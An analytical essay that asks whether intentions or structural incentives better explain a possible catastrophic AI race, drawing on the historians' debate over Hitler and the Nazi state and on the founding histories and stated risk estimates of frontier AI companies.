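# Intentions or Structures in Explaining a Catastrophic AI Race

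## What is being explained, and what intentions and structures are

An AI race is a competition to build advanced AI first, in which competitors can gain speed by giving up safety. Companies and states both take part, and many people who study the technology think the race could end in catastrophe, meaning irreversible harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. There are two broad ways to explain how capable people might bring that about. One is to look at what leaders want and choose, and the other is to look at their situation, on the view that rivals, investors and governments would push almost anyone in the same position towards the same decisions.

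Historians of Nazi Germany argued for decades over a similar choice between intentions and structures, and some of the tools they developed are useful here. The comparison is between kinds of explanation and does not imply that AI companies resemble the Nazi regime.

### Who is racing, and what speed costs

According to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, the contest in late 2026 among frontier companies, which develop the most capable AI models of their time, is largely between three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI also build their own models. In China, many more companies have competitive models, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and the food-delivery company Meituan. Gul describes these companies as competing as ferociously with one another as with foreign companies,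 so a good part of the pressure on a Chinese developer comes from domestic rivals.

The American and Chinese governments emphasize different aspects of AI. Under President Biden, American policy settled on stopping China from being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can) by restricting its access to advanced chips, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's planning agency said in November 2026 that practical applications should drive innovation, with mining, work at height and disaster relief among the priorities, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026). It is therefore unclear how far the two countries are pursuing the same goal.

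An article in Lawfare objects to calling AI competition a race because it has no finish line and rivals quickly copy what a leader learns. Both points seem right. But competitors still have reason to hurry as long as a lead of a few months brings customers, investment or military advantage, and the worry about safety depends only on that incentive.

Competition reduces safety mostly by limiting the time companies spend on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less careful competitor. Much of the possible harm would also fall on third parties, which weakens a company's reason to pay for prevention. Still, competition does not automatically lead to danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the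 outcome.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three anonymous rounds, in which they could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave "competitive dynamics" a 16.6% chance (95% interval 12.0% to 21.6%) of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific precautions. This figure is an average of opinions, and catastrophic harm included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a far lower bar than extinction. When the experts assumed pragmatic precautions were in place, five risks stayed above 10%, but competitive dynamics did not, so the panel evidently thought this danger more tractable than some others.

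### Three things "intention" can mean

An intention is what a person aims at, together with the risks they foresee and accept. It can therefore mean wanting the catastrophe, wanting to win the race, or knowingly accepting a risk of catastrophe for the sake of something else. Evidence for one of these states of mind is not evidence for another, but people who make accusations often confuse them.

Almost nobody is accused of wanting the catastrophe. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) believes that practically no one wants to destroy the world, but that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of destroying it for a large personal benefit.

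Many people want to win the AI race, for different reasons. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) mentions profit, economic and military competition between countries, and groups who want much faster progress for utopian ends. None of these aims includes disaster. Someone with one of these aims may even think the race is safe. The same paper notes that some people intuitively consider the risks insignificant compared with the benefits, though it finds no compelling argument for that intuition.

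Accepting a risk takes a belief as well as a desire, and here the law has a helpful ladder. Krueger's essay draws on it, and so does a comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online post about the terminology:

- intent: the person seeks the harm
- oblique intent: the person seeks something else and knows that the harm will follow
- recklessness: the person knows that the harm may follow
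- negligence: the person does not know this, but should
- accident: nobody could expect the person to know

Wanting the catastrophe is the strongest form of intention. Knowingly accepting a risk of it is recklessness, or oblique intent if the harm is close to certain. Negligence is not a form of intention, because people cannot accept a risk they never saw, even if they should have seen it. Which of these applies to AI leaders therefore depends largely on what they believe, and asking them may not settle it. In a comment on Krueger's essay, Evan R. Murphy suggested saying "gross negligence" or "recklessness" instead of "accident". Rob Bensinger replied that researchers who hear the word "recklessness" may well examine their own feelings, find nothing reckless, and decide that they are not at fault.

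The open question is therefore about wanting to win and accepting the risk, and a leader can do one without the other. A leader who cares little about winning might still accept the risk, believing that someone worse would otherwise build the same system. That leader chooses to accept the risk, but does so because of the rivals.

### Accident, misuse and structure

A structure is the set of rivals, rewards, rules and institutions that a person faces and cannot change alone, though a group might. For example, a company that slows down by itself may only fall behind, but several companies could slow down together.

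The idea entered the discussion of AI risk through Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. At the time, most analysts divided the risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, especially with malice, and accidents, where AI systems behave in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels direct attention to the last step in an often much longer causal chain, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. Their historical example is the railway before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped cause and widen the war. If it is right, the railways did great harm even though they ran as intended and nobody misused them.

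Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers both how AI changes the situation decision-makers face and how that situation changes what they do with AI. In a race, both happen at once. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, later made the resulting feedback loops a separate category. As an example of the second effect, Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, on autonomous weapons. Work expected the United States to pursue them only if its adversaries did and the speed of their machines put American forces at a disadvantage.

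The perspectives differ on the counterfactual question of what would have happened if one cause had been different and the rest the same. People who think in terms of misuse or accident assume that a better-behaved individual would have made harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

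The test can be applied to the AI race in two ways. In the first, someone more cautious replaces the head of a frontier company, while the rivals, investors and laws stay the same. If the danger barely changes, structure explains more of it. This could happen because the new head ends up making the same decisions, or because the new head holds back and a competitor takes the company's place. A leader who holds back had a real choice, even though it didn't help. In the second version, the original head stays and the rivals are removed. If the company still hurries, the explanation lies closer to what its head wants.

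The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018 shows how the test works and where it gets awkward. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressed to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. A different engineer would have faced the same pressure, but whether to cut the unit was one person's decision. The chief executive was part of the structure the engineers worked within, and was in turn working within the structure of the market. So whether intention or structure is the better explanation depends on whose decision is being explained. In a frontier company, the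 answer could easily differ between a safety researcher and the head of the firm.

Other classifications use different criteria. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, has a category of structural risks for harms that arise among many agents where no single agent is at fault. This differs from the counterfactual criterion. Suppose five companies all cut their testing, and any four doing so would have been enough for disaster. No one company's restraint would have prevented it, but all five may still be at fault. *TASRA* (2023) classifies society-wide risks by whose actions lead to them, whether those actors are unified and whether they are deliberate. *The AI risk repository* (2024) records which entity caused a risk and whether it did so intentionally. The labels "intentional" and "unintentional" poorly describe a risk that somebody foresaw and took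 anyway, which is the most important accusation in an AI race.

Some writers doubt that the sorting is worth doing. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. Its author later commented that things go wrong through malintent, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture of all three, and that it is unclear what "mostly" incentives would mean. Krueger, by contrast, is willing to call the large majority of existential risk from AI structural.

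The objection succeeds against sorting whole disasters into categories. It is much weaker against the counterfactual test, which estimates how far the danger would fall without each factor, because one factor in a mixture can still matter more than another. The test cannot always give percentages. If a reckless leader and a ruthless rival are both necessary for a disaster, removing either one prevents it, and there is no sensible way to say what share each contributed. Incompetence should also stay on the list of factors, since a hurried team can make a fatal mistake that nobody wanted and that didn't depend on pressure from a rival.

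### What the historians' dispute offers, and where it differs

Historians faced a version of this problem in explaining how the Nazi state came to murder Europe's Jews. Intentionalists explained the state's policy mainly by Hitler's aims, and functionalists mainly by how the state worked. The British historian Tim Mason established these names in his 1981 essay *Intention and explanation*, where he saw the dispute as one about both methods of interpretation and the historian's moral and political responsibility.

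This debate is useful for the AI case because it ran for a long time while the evidence kept improving, so one can see which arguments held up. The first overviews of the Holocaust rested almost entirely on German documents captured by the Allies. After the collapse of communism, historians gained access to archives in eastern Europe and to sources such as the appointment and telephone log of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. Christopher Browning's introduction *The Development of Holocaust Research* credits the controversy with generating a tremendous amount of research, and reports a surprising degree of consensus afterwards. According to Bessel's *Functionalists vs. Intentionalists* (2003), most serious historians of the regime were by then both to some extent. Critics also objected to functionalism on moral grounds, accusing functionalists of ignoring individual responsibility. Rohin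 Shah, answering Krueger, made a related point about the word "structural", which to Shah suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

The differences between the Holocaust and an AI catastrophe are large, beginning with hostility. Nobody in the dispute doubted that Hitler hated Jews. According to Browning (2023), in *Hitler, Antisemitism, and the Final Solution*, virtually all historians now agree that Hitler's goals stayed relatively fixed while timing and methods remained extremely flexible; the hard question is how the goals became policy. An intentionalist could start from two decades of murderous speeches and writings, whereas a student of the AI race has only evidence of ambition and the acceptance of risk. The moral difference is as large as the evidential one, because the Nazi regime set out to destroy its victims, while an AI catastrophe would be a side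 effect that the people who caused it did not want and might not survive.

The AI catastrophe has also not happened, and may never happen. Historians of Nazi Germany know the ending, and Browning warns of a "teleological temptation" to treat what the Nazis finally did as what Hitler had planned all along. In 1940 officials drew up a scheme to deport Europe's Jews to Madagascar, which lapsed when Germany failed to defeat Britain. Browning argues that if they had carried it out, historians would now treat it as proof that Hitler had long before thought through the fate of the Jews. Writers on AI can make a similar mistake by imagining an ending and then arranging today's remarks to lead up to it. It is safer to explain conduct that raises the risk, such as a skipped test or an early release, because that can be observed now.

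The records are patchy even for Nazi Germany. They are plentiful at some local and middle levels but scarce at the top, because Hitler avoided paperwork and the SS destroyed key files. With AI the pattern is nearly reversed, since the leaders talk in public constantly while most of the internal messages and government papers that might confirm or contradict what they say remain closed. Public talk also serves other purposes, such as attracting investors and swaying legislators, so it is weaker evidence of intention than its volume suggests.

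Finally, the two cases differ in structure. Nazi agencies competed for Hitler's favour within one state, whereas AI companies compete for customers, staff and capital, and no authority stands above the American and Chinese governments. A mechanism that depends on subordinates pleasing one leader might well operate inside a company or a ministry, but between rival companies or states it would need some substitute for the leader.

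## How historians argued about Hitler's intentions and the Nazi state

The dispute came into the open in May 1979, when historians met at Cumberland Lodge, a conference house near Windsor, to discuss "The National Socialist Regime and German Society". Bessel, who attended, later noted how little of the programme had dealt with the murder of the Jews. The detailed papers covered subjects such as the civil service, local government, the Nazi party's storm troopers and economic policy. The historians were arguing about who really made decisions in Nazi Germany, and the Holocaust became the main subject of the dispute only over the following years.

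According to Mason, German historians had already been arguing for about eleven years, mostly in book reviews and scattered passages of articles. His 1981 essay criticised both sides and urged historians to move beyond the terms of the debate. But the names for the two sides stuck, and textbooks organised the subject around them for years.

Mason was not neutral. Bessel explains that much of the attack on the intentionalists came from a Marxist view that events have an underlying logic. On this view, a historian who takes leaders' stated aims at face value has explained nothing. On the other side, the German historian Karl Dietrich Bracher had complained in 1976 that colleagues who described the regime's conduct as almost normal, unplanned power politics were making its barbarity disappear as a moral problem.

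Both complaints have some force. A leader's wishes explain an outcome only if the leader had the power to bring it about and it would not have happened anyway. But most governments have committees and rivalries, so describing those of the Nazi state does not explain why they led to murder.

### The case from Hitler's aims

The American historian Lucy Dawidowicz argued the simplest form of the intentionalist case, that Hitler had decided on the murder of the Jews by 1919 and afterwards lacked only the opportunity. Her best evidence is how early and steadily he spoke of it. In 1919 he wrote that the final goal must be the removal of the Jews altogether. In *Mein Kampf* he wrote that if twelve or fifteen thousand Jews had faced poison gas in the First World War, millions of German soldiers would not have died in vain. Most of his statements were vaguer, but Dawidowicz thought this was how Nazis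 talked. She pointed out that Himmler used similar language to SS generals in October 1943, when he had no reason to hide anything.

But "removal" can also mean expulsion, which the Nazis attempted until 1941. In May 1940 Himmler gave Hitler a memorandum that proposed sending the Jews overseas, perhaps to a colony in Africa, and rejected the physical extermination of a people as "un-German and impossible". Browning recounts that Hitler found the paper "very good and correct". If Hitler had settled on extermination twenty years earlier, Himmler, who later organised it, apparently did not know. Hitler had also told the head of the navy in May 1939 that he did not think some future problems through to the end.

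Klaus Hildebrand defended a version of intentionalism that doesn't depend on an early plan. In the title of his essay in the 1981 conference volume, he asked whether the regime was a monocracy or a polycracy. Hachtmann (2018) defines a polycracy as a state that rests on several pillars of rule instead of a single ruler. Hildebrand accepted that Nazi government was chaotic, but held that Hitler's racial dogma was fundamental to the genocide, and even suggested calling the movement "Hitlerism". This explains why the rivalries all pushed in the same direction, which chaos alone cannot explain, because agencies competing to please a different ruler might have competed over roads or housing.

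Hildebrand's emphasis on Hitler's dogma explains the timing less well. By Browning's account, Hitler's world view had settled by the late 1920s, and an unchanging world view cannot by itself explain why mass murder began in 1941. Hildebrand's supporters could answer that the war provided the opportunity, which is surely right, but that opportunity was part of the situation, not of Hitler's dogma.

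Bracher, by contrast, thought the chaotic rivalries among Nazi agencies strengthened Hitler, because only he could settle them. That is plausible for some disputes, but the general claim is hard to test, because Hitler's stepping in can be read as a show of control and his staying out as a strategy of divide and rule.

### The case from the workings of the state

Karl Schleunes's *The Twisted Road to Auschwitz* (1970), a study of policy towards German Jews from 1933 to 1939, gave the functionalists their best-known image. The policy does not look like a plan when followed forwards from 1933, because boycott, legal discrimination and forced emigration each ran into difficulties, and rival agencies then pressed their own alternatives. The pattern continued during the war. Himmler began deporting Jews to a "reservation" around Lublin in occupied Poland, but the deportations caused such chaos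 that other Nazi leaders had almost stopped them by spring 1940. On this reading, the regime turned to murder only after expulsion had failed.

Schleunes's book stops before the killing starts, however, and a failed policy does not determine what replaces it. When their deportation schemes collapsed, the Nazi leaders could have left people where they were, but they refused for ideological reasons.

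Hans Mommsen went further and called Hitler a "weak dictator", first in a footnote to a 1966 book on the civil service. He meant that Hitler avoided decisions on matters of principle, disliked administration and left his subordinates to fight things out, not that anyone could overrule him. Hitler's will remained the strongest argument in any dispute, but he last called his cabinet together in February 1938. Mommsen argued that competition among the subordinates then made policy more extreme, a process he named cumulative radicalization.

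The evidence on Hitler's working habits is good, but it does not show that he was "weak". In August 1941 both Reinhard Heydrich, Himmler's deputy, and Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, asked to begin deporting Jews from Germany. Hitler refused, and the deportations did not start until he changed his mind in mid-September. They then began within weeks. Hitler rarely intervened, but his refusal was enough to stop Heydrich, which suggests he was strong enough to leave most things alone.

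The most detailed functionalist argument came from Martin Broszat in 1977. He was answering the writer David Irving, who had claimed that the murder of the Jews went ahead without Hitler's approval. Broszat refuted this but proposed that Hitler had never given a single comprehensive order for the killing. In his account, Hitler pressed for a Europe without Jews, and in autumn 1941 trains of deportees set off eastwards. But the army had stalled in Russia, and officials had neither the transport nor the space to send the deportees further. Some officials began killing them locally instead. This proved to be the simplest course, and by spring 1942 the local massacres had grown into a programme.

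Broszat had two main pieces of evidence. The first was that none of Hitler's close associates mentioned a specific order for total extermination in their diaries or post-war interrogations. The second was the confusion over deportations in autumn 1941. Himmler wrote in September that 60,000 German Jews would spend the winter in the Łódź ghetto and move on in spring, and then quarrelled with a local official about whether they would fit. Broszat thought the quarrel made no sense if a plan to kill them already existed.

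Browning answered these points in *A Reply to Martin Broszat Regarding the Origins of the Final Solution*, first published in German in 1981. He argued that Goebbels's silence meant little because Goebbels had lost his influence over Jewish policy. In March 1942 Goebbels was still writing of Madagascar as a possible destination for deported Jews, a month after even low-ranking Foreign Office staff had learned that the plan had been abandoned. Browning also discounted the denial by Hermann Göring, Hitler's second-in-command, that he knew of an order, because Göring was on trial for his life when he made it.

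Browning argued that Broszat had treated two decisions as one. In the summer, Hitler had asked for a plan for all of Europe. In mid-September, before that plan was ready, he abruptly decided to clear Germany first. The second decision was improvised, but that is not evidence against a purpose behind the first.

Browning also cited documents from October 1941 that show officials discussing building gassing equipment in Riga for deportees who could not work. That month, Heydrich's office refused to let some 2,000 Spanish Jews leave France for Spanish Morocco, partly because they would then be out of reach of measures planned for after the war. The refusal suggests that the Nazis no longer wanted only to be rid of these people, since letting them go to Morocco would have achieved that.

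The reply also has weaknesses. Browning relied partly on the post-war testimony of Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations, and Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, and admitted that Höss at first confused events of 1941 and 1942. He also conceded that neither interpretation could be definitively proved. His account reduced the "order" to something slighter, since Himmler and Heydrich "needed little more than a nod". This brought the two sides closer than their labels suggest, because if a nod was enough, it matters both who gave it and why others were so ready to act on it.

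### When persecution became general murder

The exchange moved the argument from Hitler's character to when in 1941 persecution became general murder, and on whose initiative, which evidence could help to settle. Browning (2005) writes in *Initiating the Final Solution* that the date is "not a trivial historical question", partly because people who wish Holocaust scholars ill are ready to exploit any error. The date also matters because it limits the possible causes, since a decision taken in July cannot have resulted from an army stalling in October.

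The main steps, largely as Browning reconstructs them, were these:

| 1941 | What changed | Where the push came from |
|---|---|---|
| From late June | SS squads shot Jews in conquered Soviet territory, mostly men | Hitler had called for a "war of destruction"; some units went beyond their instructions |
| Late July to mid-September | The squads and police units began killing women and children as well | Hitler made his expectations clear; Himmler sent men and toured the front |
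| 31 July | Göring authorised Heydrich to plan a "total solution" for Europe | Heydrich obtained the signature |
| Mid-September | Hitler agreed to deport the Jews of Germany during the war | Heydrich, Goebbels and Alfred Rosenberg, the minister for the occupied east, had all lobbied for it |
| October to December | The SS prepared gassing sites in occupied Poland, and the first began killing | SS planners, staff from the earlier murder of disabled people, and officials with overcrowded ghettos |

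The sharpest disagreement is over the second step. Browning places the turning point in the second half of July, amid the elation of victory. On 16 July Hitler told senior Nazis that Germany would never leave the conquered lands and would turn them into a "Garden of Eden" through shootings and resettlement. He gave no explicit order, but Himmler at once reassigned nearly 19,000 more men to the killing, about six times the roughly 3,000 in the original squads. An increase that large suggests that Himmler meant to expand the killing.

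Browning also argues that after military victories, Hitler's followers were most likely to propose something more radical and Hitler was most likely to approve it. The Lublin scheme followed the defeat of Poland, and the Madagascar scheme followed the defeat of France.

The Swiss historian Philippe Burrin reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about Hitler's mood. He dates the decision to late August at the earliest, when the German advance was slowing and Hitler was frustrated. Part of his evidence is Himmler's orders to the SS cavalry in the Pripet marshes at the end of July, which told them to shoot the male Jews and drive the women and children into the swamps. Because the orders still treated men and women differently, Burrin concludes that Himmler had not yet ordered the murder of everyone.

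Browning uses the same operation as evidence for the earlier date. He cites the historian Martin Cüppers's estimate that the cavalry killed some 25,000 Jews in the first two weeks of August. He argues that the new policy spread unevenly by word of mouth, reaching some squads in mid-August and the whole territory by mid-September. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long a decision at the top took to reach the units in the field. If it took several weeks, killings that became general in late August are compatible with a July decision.

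Ian Kershaw, the British historian and biographer of Hitler, thinks Hitler probably gave a verbal order to expand the killing, which Himmler or Heydrich passed on. He infers this from how sharply the range of victims and the pace of the shootings grew after mid-August. But the squad in the Baltic region had been killing faster than the others, and Himmler may instead have pressed the rest to match it, with Hitler's approval but without a new order.

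Kershaw is more cautious about the decision to murder all of Europe's Jews. According to *Why It Happened the Way It Did*, The Nation's review of his book *Fateful Choices*, he believes that nobody can trace that decision to "a single order on a specific day". The review also reports Browning's complaint that Kershaw makes Hitler too passive, merely assenting to what others propose. Hitler's refusals in August 1941 support Browning's complaint, while the lobbying before his September decision is closer to Kershaw's account.

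Other historians have proposed later dates for the decision. Christian Gerlach chose 12 December 1941, when Hitler, having just declared war on the United States, told party leaders that the annihilation of the Jews must follow. Mommsen chose July 1942, when Himmler visited Auschwitz and ordered the removal of the Jews from central Poland by the end of the year. These dates conflict less than they seem to, because a leader can ask for a plan, approve it, announce it and see it become routine over a year, and a historian can reasonably call any of these steps the decision.

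Elation and frustration may also explain different steps, with elation behind the shootings of the summer and frustration behind the camps of the winter. In *Hitler and the Holocaust*, an interview with Laurence Rees, Kershaw describes an earlier idea of deporting Europe's Jews deep into the Soviet Union to die of hunger and labour. The extermination camps in Poland replaced this idea when the eastern war went badly.

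Historians made real progress when they began to ask who had proposed each step toward the Holocaust, who could have refused, and what had just changed, instead of whether Hitler or the system caused the whole. They found that the mix of causes differed from step to step. Franz Rademacher, a junior Foreign Office official, drafted the Madagascar scheme while Himmler was separately proposing something similar, and Hitler only approved the idea. The September deportations, however, required Hitler himself to change his mind. The same method suits the AI race, where asking why a company released a particular model on a particular date is more useful than asking what drives the race in general.

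### How the dispute subsided

As early as 1985, in the first edition of *The Nazi Dictatorship*, Kershaw wrote that intention and structure "are both essential elements" of an explanation and need synthesis. Later evidence mostly supported him. After archives in eastern Europe opened, historians could follow the killing region by region through Galicia, Ukraine, Lithuania and Belarus. According to Bessel, they learned more about how much local initiative had shaped the massacres, and also about Hitler's responsibility for the decisions that led to genocide. The new material strengthened the best argument on each side, which helps explain why so many historians came to combine the two.

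Marxism also lost its standing among historians, as did the idea that stated aims are only the surface of events. In *From "Ethnic Cleansing" to Genocide to the "Final Solution"*, Browning (2010) looked back on the two schools as "unduly polarized". Bessel did not think the reconciliation was very deep, however, because the dispute over the historian's moral duty kept recurring in new controversies.

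Mommsen was not satisfied with the settlement. Browning and others had accepted parts of the functionalist case, but in 2009, in *Changing Historical Perspectives on the Nazi Dictatorship*, he complained that ideology had again displaced process in histories of the regime. He had some grounds for this complaint. Michael Burleigh's large history of the Third Reich, published in 2000, told the story as one of moral collapse and political faith and, by Bessel's account, treated the old debate about intentions and structures with disdain.

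Recent reference works do not support the complaint. In their *Introduction to Volume II* of the 2025 *Cambridge History of the Holocaust*, Fulbrook and Matthäus judge that the picture of a polycratic state, with subordinates "working towards" Hitler in Kershaw's phrase, "arguably won the scholarly case". They report that historians have stopped searching for one definitive Hitler order and now study how policy shifted over time, with initiatives from above and below reinforcing each other. They also describe growing interest in antisemitism less as a primary motive than as a stock of prejudices that people drew on selectively.

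But historians still treat ideology as part of the explanation. Browning's chapter on Hitler and the Nazi leadership opens the Cambridge volume, and his 2023 article begins with Hitler's beliefs before turning to the system that made them into policy. Historians now tend to use Hitler's ideas to explain the direction of policy, and the workings of the state to explain much of its pace and form.

Historians who use this method to divide a catastrophe into ever smaller decisions and regions can lose sight of why so many of those decisions went the same way. *Europe as Scaffolding* (Burzlaff, 2026) describes a field that has more empirical evidence than ever before but is also deeply fragmented.

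### Whether Hitler was replaceable

Few historians believe that another leader in Hitler's place would have produced much the same result, as would follow if the system alone had determined events. Rosenfeld (2013) says the prevailing view is the one in his title, *No Hitler, No Holocaust (again)*. Kershaw, whom critics have accused of making Hitler too passive, agrees, and in the interview with Rees he calls Hitler a necessary but not sufficient cause.

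How much would have changed without Hitler depends on when one imagines him gone. Mommsen thought that if the Nazis had never come to power, the authoritarian governments conservatives wanted would still have cut back Jews' civil rights and kept out Jewish immigrants from eastern Europe. Some persecution therefore looks likely without Hitler, but nothing in that programme points to mass murder. Mommsen also believed that if the officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 had succeeded, they would have stopped the murder of Jews but not restored their equal rights.

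The autumn of 1941 is harder to judge. By then, as Kershaw says, the police apparatus had a momentum of its own, though Hitler had built it up by approving each earlier step. A successor might have let the police continue, or restrained them for the sake of the war, as Göring did in 1940 when he helped to halt Himmler's resettlement of Poland on the ground that winning came first. But Göring also signed Heydrich's authorisation in July 1941, so his earlier caution is weak evidence of what he would have done in power.

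Mommsen, on the other side of the debate, argued that Hitler's racial goals would not have ended in extermination without ambitious subordinates competing for his favour and agencies that worked efficiently without asking what the work was for. This is compatible with "no Hitler, no Holocaust", because the leader and the system could each have been necessary.

Hitler's subordinates were easier to replace than he was. Kershaw compares Himmler to the architect of the murder, Heydrich to the master builder and Hitler to the client who commissioned it. Heydrich's death in June 1942, after an attack by Czechoslovak agents, provides some evidence of this. The killing went on, and the SS began emptying the Warsaw ghetto the following month. Hitler was harder to replace because the state was structured so that all of it took its direction from him. The head of an AI company may have similar influence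 over the company, but not over the race as a whole, because rivals do not need that person's approval to continue.

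## What AI leaders wanted, believed and chose

AI leaders may have started a race that none of them can end alone. A small group of people, many of whom knew one another, set out to build human-level AI when almost no customers were asking for it. Some of them wrote at the time that it could be extremely dangerous. Several later decided they could not trust whoever was ahead, so they founded another company.

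### How distrust produced one company after another

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In a 2011 interview Legg called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. The interviewer asked whether researchers should work out how to make such a system safe before building it. Legg replied that this was a chicken-and-egg problem, because people cannot make something safe without understanding how it will work. His argument is a reason to start building, but one reader objected that researchers could study a design and check its safety before anyone built it. Legg also worried that once the danger became widely known, companies or governments might secretly panic and begin an arms race.

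DeepMind is the best example for anyone who explains the race by intentions. Its founders built it because they wanted to. In 2010 it had no obvious rival, so they could have waited five years without much fear of being overtaken.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's success was probably one of the main reasons OpenAI was founded, according to Tom's Hardware. Elon Musk has since said that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously enough. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if AI was going to be developed anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to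 do it first".

Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a non-profit would hold the technology on the world's behalf. In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails OpenAI published during its later dispute with Musk.

Altman argued that AI is dangerous, that somebody will build it anyway, and that he and his colleagues had therefore better be the ones to do it. Founders of later companies reused this argument. Its conclusion depends heavily on the claim that somebody will build AI anyway, because someone who thinks AI is dangerous but can be stopped has more reason to campaign against it than to found a company.

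Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards humanity winning. OpenAI was competing for staff on the day it launched. Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and suggested raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months so that leading researchers elsewhere would take notice.

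The founders soon distrusted one another for similar reasons. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator if he chose. The talks collapsed and Musk left the board in February 2018. He founded xAI in 2023. OpenAI's leaders later complained that he had told them they would fail, "started a competitor, and then sued us", as Fortune (2024) reported.

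In another split, Dario Amodei, who had led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five other former colleagues, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company explained that it existed largely because it thought safety researchers needed to work on frontier models. It argued that some dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. This is a more developed version of Legg's chicken-and-egg argument.

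Anthropic acknowledged that such research could speed up the release of dangerous technology, and that competitive races could lead companies to deploy systems they had no good reason to trust. Because of this worry, it at first kept Claude for research after training the initial version in spring 2022. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, reports that the founders feared starting a race, and that their old company, OpenAI, started one anyway. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

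Distrust of Google led to OpenAI, and distrust within OpenAI led to Anthropic and xAI. In 2024 Sutskever co-founded another company, Safe Superintelligence. The founders' reasons often look sensible individually, but each new company gave the existing ones another rival.

Other leaders had more ordinary reasons to compete. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he hoped Google would respond, and said, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Microsoft was already very profitable, and Nadella did not have to goad a rival into releasing AI products faster. He apparently wanted the contest because he expected to gain from it. But the remark probably changed little, since Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT two months earlier. Nadella was also talking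 about search, so the remark is not evidence that he foresaw a catastrophe and accepted the risk.

### What the leaders foresaw

The leaders' own estimates of the danger are better evidence of foresight. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger was endorsing the public warning of a colleague who had just resigned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Hubinger also said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

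According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the estimate reflected Hubinger's worry about AI systems helping to build ever more capable successors, and he considered the risk from the models then on sale low. Samuel Marks, another senior researcher at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If so, concern is greatest among the people with the most power to change course.

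AI researchers had given figures like Hubinger's before. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, their median answers were 5% and 10%, depending on the question. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several more figures, which appear below with Legg's much earlier one.

| When | Who | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for human extinction within about a year of roughly human-level AI |
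| 2025 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% that things go "really, really badly" |
| By September 2026 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in 2023 | 10% to 20% for human extinction |
| By September 2026 | Elon Musk, head of xAI | As high as 20% |
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% for human extinction within a decade |

These figures cover different outcomes and periods, so averaging them would be meaningless. They are also guesses. Legg said in 2011 that nobody had a good estimate, and nobody has since found a reliable way to make one.

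Even a guess at the chance of disaster is evidence about a leader's intentions. A leader who puts that chance at 25% and carries on has foreseen the risk, so a resulting disaster would be neither an accident nor negligence.

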